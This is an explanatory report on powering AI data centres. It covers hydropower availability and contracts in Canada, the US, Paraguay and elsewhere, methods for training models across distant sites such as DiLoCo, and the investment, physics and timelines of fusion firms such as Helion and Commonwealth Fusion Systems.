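Since 2023, Hydro-Québec has needed permission from Quebec's energy minister to connect new users of 5 MW or more. The minister decides case by case and can weigh a project's economic benefits against its effects on the grid and the environment. A data centre therefore competes with battery plants and other industry for the same power, and applying first does not guarantee a connection.

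Hydro-Québec has little spare power for AI companies. It sells power abroad, and in early 2026 it began exporting to Massachusetts over a new transmission line, the New England Clean Energy Connect. The Energy Mix reported that the utility may need to import power within three years.

British Columbia instead set an amount of power for data centres in advance. In October 2025 the province announced that companies would compete every two years for 300 MW for AI and 100 MW for other data centres. Data centres drawing the full 400 MW all year would use 3.5 TWh, more than two-thirds of the expected annual output of the John Horgan dam, which became fully operational in 2025 and increased the province's supply by about 8%. The 400 MW from one round would meet about a third of the New Carlisle data centre's demand, including cooling.

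New dams could ease these limits, but those now under consideration are unlikely to generate electricity by 2030. The John Horgan dam took about ten years to build. Quebec and the neighbouring province of Newfoundland and Labrador have begun initial studies for 3,900 MW of new capacity at Churchill Falls and Gull Island. British Columbia is considering two large new projects, according to International Water Power's *B.C. revives large hydropower ambitions as electricity demand set to surge* (2026).

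Upgrades are quicker but often add less energy than their capacity suggests. BC Hydro, British Columbia's utility, plans to add a sixth generating unit of 500 MW at its Revelstoke dam, which will let the plant produce more in peak hours, but the river will not carry any more water. In Tasmania, a planned rebuild of the Tarraleah hydropower scheme would roughly double its capacity, from 90 MW to 190 MW, but raise its annual output by only about a third, from 630 to 830 GWh. BC Hydro also asked other companies in 2025 to offer 5,000 GWh a year of clean energy, an average of 570 MW, for all its customers.

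### The Columbia River

Federal law makes it hard for a large AI site to get the cheapest power on the Columbia River. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency, sells the output of federal dams to local public utilities at a rate based on the dams' costs. But if a single customer's demand grows by an average of 10 MW or more within twelve months, the 1980 Northwest Power Act classes it as a "new large single load". That threshold is about 1% of the demand of a gigawatt site. A utility that buys federal power for such a customer must pay a higher rate, which reflects the cost of new supply.

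Some local utilities own dams and can set their own terms for selling the electricity. They still have to serve the homes, farms and factories in their area, and they have sold part of the output to other utilities under long-term contracts. A utility can offer a data centre more hydropower when such a contract ends, but the previous buyer then needs another source of electricity.

New plants will add little hydropower. The United States gained 158 MW of conventional hydropower in 2025. The largest recent approval in Washington State, a federal licence for the 1,200 MW Goldendale project, is for pumped storage, so it will not add to the region's generation. A new utility customer on the Columbia may therefore depend on wind, solar or gas for any growth, even with a dam nearby.

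### Sweden, Iceland, China and Paraguay

Sweden produces about half as much hydropower as Norway, and companies there buy it through ordinary power contracts. In June 2026 the utility Fortum agreed to supply hydropower to EcoDataCenter's site in Falun for five years, according to International Water Power's *Fortum to supply hydropower to EcoDataCenter in Sweden* (2026). Norwegian developers cite Sweden to argue for faster approval. Nscale's head in Scandinavia told the Norwegian press that the economic benefits could go to Sweden if Norway did not use its own capacity.

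Iceland generates too little hydropower to run the largest AI data centers. Its dams produce a combined average of 1.5 GW, little more than half of what Fairwater Wisconsin will need.

China is the only country still building hydropower on a scale comparable with AI demand. In 2025 it began building a project on the Yarlung Zangbo river in Tibet that should generate about three times as much electricity as the Three Gorges Dam, according to the International Hydropower Association's *The year of the 'water battery'* (2026). However, much of China's hydropower comes from Sichuan and Yunnan in the south-west, which send a large share of it to coastal cities. A data centre in the south-west has to compete with those cities and local industry for electricity.

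Paraguay has more hydropower than it uses, thanks to two huge dams it shares with its neighbours. HIVE Digital Technologies has secured power and substations for a 300–400 MW computing centre, and X8 Cloud is pursuing an AI campus of similar size. The two sites together could use up to 800 MW, a sixth of the country's average hydropower output. The national electricity company has responded by changing its tariffs, requiring deposits and limiting some contracts to the end of 2027. Developers can get power there quickly but may have to renegotiate before they have paid off their equipment.

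### Buying the output of existing dams

In 2025 Google agreed to buy up to 3,000 MW of American hydropower from the power plant owner Brookfield Renewable. The first contracts cover two plants in Pennsylvania, Holtwood and Safe Harbor, with a combined capacity of 670 MW. They run for 20 years and are worth more than $3 billion.

These figures refer to maximum output. American hydropower plants average about 35% of their capacity, so 670 MW would supply about 235 MW on average and the full 3,000 MW about 1,050 MW. The two Pennsylvania plants would then generate 41 TWh over 20 years, and $3 billion would come to about 7 cents per kWh. Google is probably paying more than the 4 to 5 cents Epoch reports for Narvik.

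Google's contracts add little new electricity because the Holtwood and Safe Harbor plants already supplied the PJM grid and other customers, including the railway company Amtrak. If Google's data centres use more power and the plants generate the same amount, other PJM customers will need another source.

A contract can add supply if it pays for something that would not otherwise happen. Brookfield says it will use the revenue to renew licences and to upgrade and extend the life of its plants. About 15,700 MW of non-federal American hydropower comes up for relicensing between 2020 and 2035. At the end of 2025, the owners of 33 projects were giving up their licences, often because the plants were no longer economic. A long contract could keep such a plant running, but many of the plants at risk are smaller than 5 MW, and a large plant with willing buyers would probably have continued without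 Google.

Contracts with unbuilt plants have a stronger claim to adding electricity. Current Hydro has agreed to supply the data-centre company Digital Realty from three projects planned at existing locks and dams on the Ohio River. The projects total only 70 MW, but they would use water that now flows past without generating electricity. A law passed in May 2026 lets regulators extend the construction deadlines of about three dozen delayed American projects, which have a total capacity of 2,600 MW. If developers built all of them, their combined output would average about 900 MW.

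In Brazil, data-centre operators can buy shares in a generating company and count its output as their own supply. Scala Data Centers has done this with wind and hydropower companies. The arrangement gives the operator more control over price, but it doesn't require any change to the power plant.

### Hydropower's possible share by 2030

No organisation publishes a total for the hydropower that AI companies could still obtain, but the regional figures allow a rough estimate. The table shows average power added by 2030, assuming that data centres run at 70% of their connected capacity. It also assumes that all the new capacity is used for AI, which makes the estimate high.

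| Source | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 900 MW connects: 0.6 GW | half of the 4,200 MW reserved connects: 1.5 GW |
| Canada | one 400 MW round in British Columbia: 0.3 GW | two rounds, and as much again in Quebec: 1.1 GW |
| Google and Brookfield | first 670 MW: 0.2 GW | all 3,000 MW: 1.1 GW |
| Paraguay | 300 MW: 0.2 GW | 800 MW: 0.6 GW |
| China, Sweden and Iceland | 0.25% of hydropower output: 0.4 GW | 1% of output: 1.8 GW |
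| **Total** | **1.8 GW** | **6.0 GW** |

The figures for Quebec, China, Sweden and Iceland are assumptions rather than forecasts. The assumption for China affects the total most, since another 1% of its hydropower would add 1.7 GW. The table leaves out the Columbia utilities and a 20-year contract between Microsoft and Brookfield.

By the IEA's projection, AI-focused data centres will use an average of about 53 GW in 2030, or 35 GW more than in 2025. The hydropower in the table would cover:

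- 1.8 ÷ 35 = 5% of the growth in the low case
- 6.0 ÷ 35 = 17% of the growth in the high case

That is 3–11% of all AI electricity demand in 2030. If Norway connected every data centre with a reservation and the Columbia supplied another gigawatt, the upper figure would rise to about 16%. If AI demand grew faster than the IEA expects, the share would fall, because hydropower supply cannot grow to match it by 2030.

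Much of this hydropower would come from existing users or exports. At the 2025 rate, new plants in Canada, the United States, Norway and Sweden would add only about 2.5 GW of average output over five years, and AI companies will not get all of it.

The supply is also spread across countries. Even in the high case, no country provides more than about 1.8 GW, less than half of the 4 GW that the largest training run could need in 2030. To power that run mainly with hydropower, a developer would have to split it between sites in several countries.

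## Spreading AI work across distant sites

Most AI work does not require sending much data between distant sites. Answering a short question takes a few kilobytes in each direction, while training one large model at two sites in different countries can take terabytes every few seconds.

| Work | What travels between sites | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | a request and a reply | for each request |
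| Experiments | data and code, then results | at the start and end |
| Reinforcement learning | new weights one way, the model's attempts the other | after one or more updates |
| Low-communication training | changes to all the weights | every few dozen steps or more |
| Synchronised training | corrections to all the weights | every step |

Many remote sites are also large enough to train a model on their own. If Narvik used its 92 MW of IT power to run H100s under the same assumptions as the 1 GW example, it would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, more than Ostrovsky's figure for a recent frontier training run. Developers need to split a run only when it requires more power than one site can supply.

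### Synchronised training

Chips in a training job normally exchange data constantly. *Agora* (2026) says the links between them usually need delays of less than ten microseconds and bandwidth of hundreds of gigabits per second. Light takes five microseconds to travel one kilometre through optical fibre, so the parts of the job that communicate most have to stay on one campus. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the company built its Fairwater data centres on two storeys partly to shorten the cables.

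Between sites, developers use data parallelism, which needs only one exchange per training step:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the weights and receives a different share of the step's data, called the batch.
2. Each site runs its share through the model and calculates a gradient, which gives a correction for every weight.
3. The sites send each other their gradients and average them.
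4. Every site applies the same averaged correction. The copies match again, and the next step begins.

Apart from rounding, the result is the same as processing the whole batch in one place. But a slow site or link leaves the chips at the other sites idle.

Suppose two sites 3,000 km apart train a model with a trillion (10¹²) weights, and the correction to each weight takes two bytes. A 10 terabit-per-second (Tbit/s) link between the sites carries data in both directions at once.

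| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data each site sends per step | 10¹² × 2 bytes | 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits |
| Transfer time | 16 terabits ÷ 10 Tbit/s | 1.6 seconds |
| Signal delay | 3,000 km × 5 microseconds | 0.015 seconds |

The distance accounts for only about 1% of the exchange time. If computing takes 5 seconds per step, the exchange makes training 32% slower. Developers can reduce this slowdown by sending the gradients for the model's last layers while the chips are still working on the earlier ones. Buying more capacity would also help, with a 100 Tbit/s link cutting the slowdown to 3.5%.

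Links of that capacity already exist over shorter distances. The cloud company WhiteFiber has connected two data centres 83 km apart at 136 Tbit/s, according to *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), a page from its storage supplier, WEKA. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the link uses 12 strands of fibre and is available to business customers. The link could carry the example's 16 terabits in about 0.12 seconds.

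### Exchanging updates less often

A developer without such a link can let each site train alone for many steps before the sites combine their results. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a set number of steps, then calculates how much each weight has changed since the last exchange. The sites average these changes, and a second optimiser uses the average to update the shared model. This optimiser keeps some momentum from earlier updates, which gives better models than simple averaging. Every site then continues from the new shared weights.

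If the sites in the example exchange data every 100 steps, they send 16 terabits every 500 seconds instead of every 5 seconds. The table shows how much waiting this adds if the sites don't compute during transfers.

| Link capacity | Slowdown, exchange every step | Slowdown, exchange every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Tbit/s | 320% | 3.2% |
| 10 Tbit/s | 32% | 0.3% |
| 100 Tbit/s | 3.5% | 0.04% |

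Later versions of DiLoCo send the model in pieces while training continues. The example would then need an average of only 32 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).

This method could produce a worse model, because the copies learn from different data and diverge between exchanges, and averaging them is not equivalent to training one copy on all the data. Tests so far have found little or no loss of quality. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), models with 4 billion and 10 billion weights made better predictions when trained with DiLoCo than with ordinary data parallelism, and DiLoCo used less than a hundredth of the communication.

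In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) compared benchmark scores. They divided the chips into eight groups and exchanged each piece of the model once every 24 steps.

| Model and test | Ordinary training | Low-communication training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion weights, text | 70.1 | 69.8 |
| 5 billion weights, images | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| 2.8 billion active weights, text | 68.4 | 67.9 |
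| 2.8 billion active weights, images | 54.9 | 55.1 |

Differences this small could be due to chance. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also describes training a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, over links of only 2–5 Gbit/s. It reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation.

None of these results shows what would happen to a frontier model. The largest model tested is about an eightieth the size of the one in the example, and exchanging every 100 steps gives the copies about four times as long to drift apart as exchanging every 24. The trend with size is encouraging, as Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that their method compared better with ordinary training as models grew. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) noted that researchers had hardly studied how such models perform after fine-tuning, the further training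 that prepares a model for particular tasks, but the 2026 work found no harm at that stage.

Sites can also shrink each update by storing it less precisely. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated a 1,000 km link and found that it could carry three times as many updates at 5 bits per weight as at 16. On a small test problem, 5 bits raised the model's error by 0.4% and 4 bits raised it by 1.8%. A small language model tolerated even 1 bit early in training, but Reddy did not test how much precision a language model needs later.

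The newest version of DiLoCo also suits sites with an uncertain power supply, because no group of chips waits for the others. If one site loses power, the rest continue, and it catches up when its power returns. Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips, split into eight groups, with each chip failing about once a year. The groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could also drop failed chips.

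They also tested adding chips that were available only part of the time. When four times the usual number of chips were available for half the computation, a run finished in 62% of the normal time, compared with 80% for conventional training. A hydropower site with surplus electricity in the wet season could join a run this way, but its owner would have to find other power in the dry season or pay for idle chips.

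### Epoch AI's design for a 10 GW run

The most detailed public plan for a very large training run split across sites uses ordinary synchronised training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, published in October 2025, describes hypothetical data centres beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each plant with roughly 300–800 MW to spare. A 4,800 km ring of fibre would connect the data centres. Together they would draw 10 GW and do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, a hundred times the computation used to train Grok 4.

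The model has 72 trillion weights and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, so training takes about 1.8 million steps of just under 5 seconds each. At two bytes per weight, the sites must exchange about 1,150 terabits per step. Epoch AI assumes each section of the ring can carry 6,000 terabits per second, thirty times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. At that rate, the transfer takes about 0.19 seconds, and the signal takes another 0.024 seconds to travel round the ring. Even if the exchanges never overlap with computing, they add no more than five days to the run.

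The network would cost about $410 million, of which $290 million is for laying the fibre and $120 million is for switches. Epoch puts the data-centre buildings at $90 billion and the servers at $150 billion, so the network is less than 0.2% of the total.

That is probably too low, because Epoch's cost assumptions do not list the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light and back. The ring would need about 345,000 transceivers running at 800 Gbit/s each, which would cost about $3.5 billion at an illustrative $10,000 apiece. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis says Microsoft has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. But even $10 billion would be about 4% of the cost of the buildings and servers in Epoch's scenario.

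The batch size is a more serious uncertainty. Epoch extrapolated it from research on smaller runs, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used batches of at most 63 million tokens. If batches could not grow beyond that, each step would take less than 0.3 seconds to compute. A 0.21-second exchange would then lengthen the run by up to about 80%, unless the sites kept computing during the exchange or exchanged data less often.

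Every site must also hold a complete copy of the model, so the smallest site limits the model's size. *FoMoE* (2026) treats this as one of the two main barriers to training across sites, along with link capacity. This limit matters little for sites as large as Epoch's. A 300 MW site could hold about 1,530 racks of 72 Nvidia chips. Microsoft gives the memory of such a rack as more than 14 terabytes, so the site would have over 21,000 terabytes in total. The weights of Epoch's model take up 144 terabytes, and the working data for training, which needs several times that, would still fit.

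Epoch concludes that splitting a training run across distant sites is feasible, but developers will probably build multi-gigawatt sites first. A single campus has fewer links that can fail and needs simpler software. It also avoids the need to negotiate fibre permits across many states, and it could run future training methods that require more communication. Epoch expects companies to split runs when they cannot get enough power in one place, most likely at scales above 10 GW.

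The switch could come earlier, because even Fairwater Wisconsin will be too small for a 4 GW run in 2030. Microsoft has already linked that site to another.

### Which developers train across sites

Google has the clearest record of training a model across several sites. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of that year, across several data centres with ordinary synchronised training. Google did the same for Gemini 2.5, using groups of 8,960 of its own chips. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the chips were computing for 93.4% of the run and attributes almost all of the lost time to hardware failures, so delays between sites seem to have wasted little time.

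Epoch suspects that the Gemini 2.5 run used two to four neighbouring data-centre buildings. Google's Iowa and Nebraska cluster, one of its two main clusters of data centres, is about 100 km across, according to slides from the machine-learning conference ICML.

OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster, according to *Multicluster training*, a page of technical notes by Glenn Lockwood. The evidence that Anthropic has done this is weaker. In September 2024, SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* described Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as carrying out plans to train across several campuses.

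Microsoft has built the longest link that a company has announced for spreading AI work across sites. It connects Fairwater Wisconsin to a second Fairwater site in Atlanta, roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) away, which opened in October 2025, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says it had to spread the work because of the availability of land and power. OpenAI and Microsoft's researchers are among the users, but the announcement does not name any model trained at both sites. In 2025, Nvidia tested training a model of 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

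Other suppliers expect more such links. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data* that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that join data centres in different regions.

Volunteers and small companies also train models together over the ordinary internet, which is different from linking one company's campuses. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that the computation used in these projects is growing about 20-fold a year. It concludes that the method is technically feasible at frontier scale, but that the participants probably won't gather enough chips this decade.

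### Reinforcement learning and experiments

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts is a form of inference and can take much of the computation. The machines that generate attempts can work without contacting each other, so a developer can put them at one site and the trainer at another.

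Suppose only 100 Gbit/s connects the two sites. A million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, at four bytes per token, come to 40 gigabytes and take about 3 seconds to send. Sending new weights for the trillion-weight model takes 160 seconds. The machines generating attempts can keep using the old weights while the new ones arrive, although attempts by an outdated model are less useful for training.

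*TensorHub* (2026) tested this arrangement with the trainer and generators in separate data centres. Every generating chip waited 7.8 seconds for new weights because all of them were fetching copies over the same slow connection. When the researchers instead sent one copy between the sites and let the other machines fetch it locally, the first two chips waited 2.5 seconds and the rest about 0.45 seconds.

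Much slower connections can also work. In April 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect began training INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight reasoning model, with 18 contributors in America, Australia and northern Europe, according to Import AI (2025).

Experiments are even easier to move, as long as each one fits at a single site. The developer sends the data once, and researchers can then run many experiments on it and retrieve the results.

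### Inference at a distant hydropower site

Inference needs little network capacity when users send and receive text. At 0.6 Wh per short chatbot reply, the Narvik site could answer about 51,000 requests a second at its full load of 110 MW. If each request and its reply totaled 10 kilobytes, the traffic would be about 4 Gbit/s. Images and video would need much more.

Distance also adds little delay. A signal takes 30 milliseconds to travel 3,000 km and back, or perhaps twice that if the cable takes an indirect route. Epoch notes that commercial models typically take seconds to produce their first token. If a model takes two seconds, the distance adds 1.5–3% to the wait. An agent that exchanged 200 messages in sequence with a user's computer would lose 6–12 seconds in total.

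Inference, experiments and reinforcement-learning attempts can run at a distant hydropower site with an ordinary commercial network connection. Synchronised training can run there only if the developer can get dedicated fibre with a capacity of tens of terabits per second or more. Low-communication training needs much less capacity, but nobody has publicly shown that it works for a frontier model.

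Even with good fibre, joining the largest training run is rarely the best use of a small site. Narvik's 92 MW would add only 9% to a run that used all of New Carlisle's 1,037 MW, and the run would then depend on another long link. If New Carlisle were also serving users or running experiments, its owner could instead move 92 MW of that work to Narvik, freeing the same amount of power for training at New Carlisle without splitting the run. The owner would need to link the two sites for training only once New Carlisle had no other work left to move.

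## Fusion investment and when it could supply power

Fusion could in principle supply firm power almost anywhere. Microsoft and Google have agreed to buy electricity from planned fusion plants, but nobody has built a fusion machine that generates more electricity than it uses. The company with the earliest target plans to start its first plant in 2028. The director of a leading American fusion laboratory expects commercial plants around the middle of the century.

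### How fusion releases energy

When two light atomic nuclei join, the products have slightly less mass than the original nuclei, and the missing mass becomes energy. Most designs join two heavy forms of hydrogen. Deuterium has one proton and one neutron in its nucleus, and tritium has one proton and two neutrons:

**deuterium + tritium → helium + neutron + energy**

A kilogram of this fuel would release about 94 million kWh of heat. If a plant turned 40% of the heat into electricity, about 64 kg would run the 1 GW facility in the worked example for 100 days. Companies can extract deuterium from water, but tritium is radioactive and very rare in nature.

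Nuclei carry positive charges and repel each other, so they join only if they collide at very high speed. The fuel must be hot enough to become a plasma, a gas in which electrons have separated from nuclei. The sun's core is at about 15 million °C, but a fusion machine has to be much hotter because it cannot match the sun's pressure. The usual minimum for commercial fusion is about 100 million °C, according to *Sam Altman’s fusion startup Helion Energy hits 150 million degree plasma temperature* (Blum, 2026).

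Heat alone is not enough. The plasma must also be dense, so that nuclei collide often, and it must keep its heat long enough for many of them to fuse. Physicists combine the three requirements in one number:

**triple product = density × temperature × confinement time**

Confinement time measures how quickly the plasma loses its heat, not how long the machine runs. A low-density design can compensate with a long confinement time, and vice versa.

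### Magnetic, laser and pulsed designs

Magnetic designs use a plasma far thinner than air and try to keep it hot for around a second or longer. The most common is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets and a current through the plasma create a twisted magnetic field. In a stellarator, the shape of the external coils produces the twist (*Too cheap to meter?*, 2026), so the coils must be very precise.

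Laser designs compress a small fuel capsule to many times the density of lead. The fuel fuses in less than a billionth of a second, before it can fly apart. A power plant would have to repeat this with new capsules several times a second.

Some pulsed designs, including Helion's, combine the two approaches. They hold a plasma with magnets and then compress it quickly, which gives a medium density and confinement time, according to MIT.

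### Fusion gain and net electricity

Fusion gain (Q) is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to heat the fuel. A gain above 1 is an important physics result, but it does not mean that the machine could supply power.

In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, delivered 2.05 megajoules (MJ) of laser light to a capsule and got 3.15 MJ of fusion energy, a gain of about 1.5. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) notes that the lasers drew about 422 MJ of electricity. The fusion energy was less than 1% of that, and a steam turbine would have turned it into about 1.3 MJ of electricity, or 0.3% of what the lasers used.

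A plant that makes electricity from heat breaks even when:

**gain = 1 ÷ (share of electricity that reaches the fuel × share of heat turned into electricity) − 1**

The formula subtracts 1 because the plant can also recover heat from the energy it put into the fuel. In the 2022 experiment, about 0.5% of the electricity reached the capsule. With a turbine that converts 40% of the heat into electricity, those lasers would need a gain of more than 500. Lasers that were 10% efficient would need a gain of 24, and a magnetic machine that delivered half its electricity to the fuel would need a gain of 4. Real plants need higher gains because they must also run pumps, cooling and other equipment, and have electricity left to sell.

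### Who is paying for fusion

Fusion startups raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, compared with $3.3 billion in all of 2025, according to PitchBook data reported by TechSpot. The number of private fusion companies has doubled in five years to more than 50. Total private investment exceeded $13 billion by June, and 17 startups had each raised more than $100 million (Stanciuc (2026), in *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each*).

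This is a lot of money for fusion but little by AI standards. At Epoch AI's general price, $3.8 billion would build a data centre with 100 MW of IT power. The five technology companies whose spending the IEA tracks will spend about that much every two days in 2026.

Two American companies, Helion and Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), raised nearly two-fifths of the 2026 money. They also have the closest links to AI companies:

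| | Helion | CFS |
|---|---|---|
| Investors from AI and technology | Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, SoftBank, Reid Hoffman, Dustin Moskovitz | Google, Nvidia, Bill Gates |
| Buyers | Microsoft (50 MW), the steelmaker Nucor (500 MW plant planned) | Google (200 MW), the Italian energy company Eni |
| First plant | Orion, 50 MW, Washington State | ARC, 400 MW, Virginia |

Altman led Helion's $500 million funding round in 2021 and put in $375 million personally, according to GeekWire.

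Investment is stronger evidence of confidence than a purchase contract. Microsoft will buy Orion's electricity only if the project succeeds, so it loses little if the plant never opens. When Microsoft signed in 2023, its president, Brad Smith, said the company would not have signed unless it was optimistic about engineering progress. Robert Rosner, a physicist at the University of Chicago, called the deal "the most audacious thing I've ever heard" (Fortune (2023)).

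### How Helion's machine works

Helion wants to generate electricity without a steam turbine. Its machine is a long tube with magnets around it, and each pulse lasts less than a millisecond. Helion's *FAQ & technical resources* describes the steps:

1. The machine heats fuel into a plasma at each end of the tube. Each plasma forms a ring whose own current helps to create the magnetic field that holds it together.
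2. Magnets drive the two rings towards each other at a million miles an hour (1.6 million km/h).
3. The rings merge in the centre, and a stronger magnetic field squeezes them until they pass 100 million °C.
4. Nuclei fuse, and the energy they release makes the plasma expand.
5. The expanding plasma pushes against the magnetic field. This induces a current in the coils, which recharges the capacitors that powered the pulse.

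The last step works best with deuterium and helium-3, a light form of helium, because their fusion produces only charged particles. When deuterium and tritium fuse, a neutron carries off about 80% of the energy, and because it has no charge, it passes through the magnetic field without pushing on it. A deuterium and helium-3 fuel will still release some neutrons, since some deuterium nuclei will fuse with each other. Helium-3 is rare, and Helion plans to make its own by fusing deuterium.

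Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, argues that this design can generate electricity with a gain below 1. In Kirtley (2025), *How to make fusion electricity without ignition*, the central claim is that the circuits can recover about 95% of the energy put into each pulse, so fusion has to replace only the small part they lose. If *h* is the share of a pulse's energy that heats the fuel and *r* is the share of all the energy that the circuits recover afterwards, a pulse produces a surplus when:

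**gain > (1 − r) ÷ (r × h)**

| Share that heats the fuel (h) | Share recovered (r) | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 0.06 |
| 10% | 95% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 85% | 1.8 |

The formula treats fusion energy as if the circuits recovered it as efficiently as the rest of the energy. This is optimistic, because the circuits can't recover the energy that neutrons carry away. Even with this assumption, the gain Helion needs varies thirtyfold across these cases, and physicists disagree about which case is realistic.

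Kirtley says nearly all the energy the magnetic field applies ends up in the plasma. *The Challenge for Adiabatically Heated FRC Based D-He Fusion* (2026), a paper in the Journal of Fusion Energy, finds that most of the magnetic energy goes into the empty space around the plasma. The circuits then have to send a lot of energy back and forth to heat a little fuel, and lose some of it each time. The paper also calculates that a machine with a magnetic field below 25 tesla must confine the plasma for more than 10 milliseconds, over ten times the length of Helion's pulses. Helion's current prototype has a peak field of just over 15 tesla.

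The German physicist Karl Lackner disputes another assumption, that Helion can keep the nuclei much hotter than the electrons around them. Its design requires this because hot electrons radiate energy away and take up pressure without fusing. Kirtley (2023) argued that experiments and theory both support unequal temperatures in this kind of plasma. Neuhauser (2026) reports in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that Lackner found the difference probably would not last in a power plant. Helion replies that each pulse ends before the nuclei can cool, and that its circuits recover energy much better than older estimates assume.

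A remark by Kirtley suggests that the margin is thin. He told TechCrunch that halving the losses in the power electronics could double the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *Helion Seeks Up to $175 Million in Federal Chip Funding* (2026). If that is literally true, the electronics lose twice as much power as the machine would deliver, and losses 50% higher than planned would reduce the output to zero.

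### Helion's tests and its 2028 promise

Helion's seventh prototype, Polaris, is 19 metres long and began operating at the end of 2024. In February 2026 the company announced that Polaris had reached 150 million °C and had become the first privately built machine to produce measurable fusion from deuterium and tritium (Helion (2026)). Ryan McBride, a plasma physicist at the University of Michigan, reviewed the data and said they showed evidence of both results.

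The temperature is impressive, but it is only one of the three factors in the triple product. Helion did not include figures for density, confinement time, fusion energy or recovered electricity in its announcement, and these would do more than the temperature to settle the dispute with its critics.

Helion has also made its goal for Polaris easier. In 2021 it said the prototype would show net electricity, possibly as soon as 2024. It now aims only to convert some fusion energy into electricity, and says the term "net electricity" was unclear (Helion's *Converting fusion energy into electricity*). Polaris could meet the new goal while using far more electricity than it produces. Showing that it has met even this goal will take careful measurement, because nearly all the energy returning to the capacitors will be energy Helion put in.

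Helion's promise to Microsoft has changed too. In the summer of 2025, Helion said it was on track to supply electricity from Orion by 2028. It now says on its website that the plant will "begin initial operations in 2028", but doesn't define the phrase. Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, told a conference in 2026 that the plant would not reach its full 50 MW in 2028. She said the contract requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028. Neuhauser reports that the plant will not reach full power before 2029 or 2030.

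Helion began work on the site at Malaga, Washington, in July 2025 and on the generator building in 2026, according to Helion's *The world's first fusion power plant*. In February, however, the company was not yet assembling the fusion machine because engineers were still refining its design. Helion is building the plant before it has shown that the machine inside can produce net electricity. This saves time if Polaris succeeds, but a disappointing result could force expensive changes.

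Investors have accepted that risk. In June 2026 Helion raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, nearly three times its valuation in January 2025 (Mathur, 2026, *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round*). It added $35 million in September (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty*). In October it signed a letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $175 million to develop better power semiconductors, in return for a minority stake. The two sides still need to sign a final agreement.

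### Commonwealth Fusion Systems

CFS is building a tokamak, the fusion design that physicists have studied most. Its main innovation is making the magnets from high-temperature superconductors, which carry current without resistance and can produce stronger fields than older superconductors.

Stronger magnetic fields allow a smaller machine. If the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure stays the same, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the field. The CFS prototype, SPARC, has a design field of 12.2 tesla at the centre of the plasma, compared with 5.3 tesla for ITER, the much larger international tokamak under construction in France. By this simple rule, SPARC would have about 28 times as much fusion power per cubic metre as ITER.

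SPARC was almost 80% complete in the summer of 2026, according to Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *SPARC progress, DOE Milestone approvals reflect CFS power plant maturity*. In late August the company expected to start operating it "in coming months". It will begin with low-power plasmas and increase the power gradually.

The company has good reasons to expect a gain above 1. It designed SPARC for a gain above 10, so the machine could fall well short of that and still exceed 1. Early reviewers worried most about the magnets, and engineers have since tested 13 of the large ones that surround the chamber, which performed almost identically. Operators can also reach the target in more than one way, for example with the strongest field and a calmer plasma, or with a weaker field and a higher plasma pressure (Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*). This account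 comes from the company's own blog, but decades of tokamak experiments support the basic physics.

When CFS raised $1.8 billion in 2021, it expected SPARC to demonstrate net fusion energy in 2025. By the summer of 2025, the expected date had slipped to 2027. SPARC will not generate electricity, so even a gain of 10 would leave much of a power plant untested.

ARC, the power plant planned by Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), should deliver 400 MW of net electricity to the grid in Chesterfield County, Virginia, in the early 2030s. A panel of 14 independent experts convened by the US Department of Energy has reviewed its preconceptual design, an early stage that checks whether the main systems can work together. CFS has also applied for a grid connection, through the same kind of process as any other new power plant.

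Google agreed in June 2025 to buy half of ARC's output. The agreement depends on SPARC achieving net fusion energy (*Google announces power purchase agreement with Commonwealth Fusion*, Nuclear News, 2025). In September 2025 Eni signed a contract worth more than $1 billion for electricity from the same plant. CFS can show these contracts to lenders, but it won't earn revenue from electricity under either one until ARC runs.

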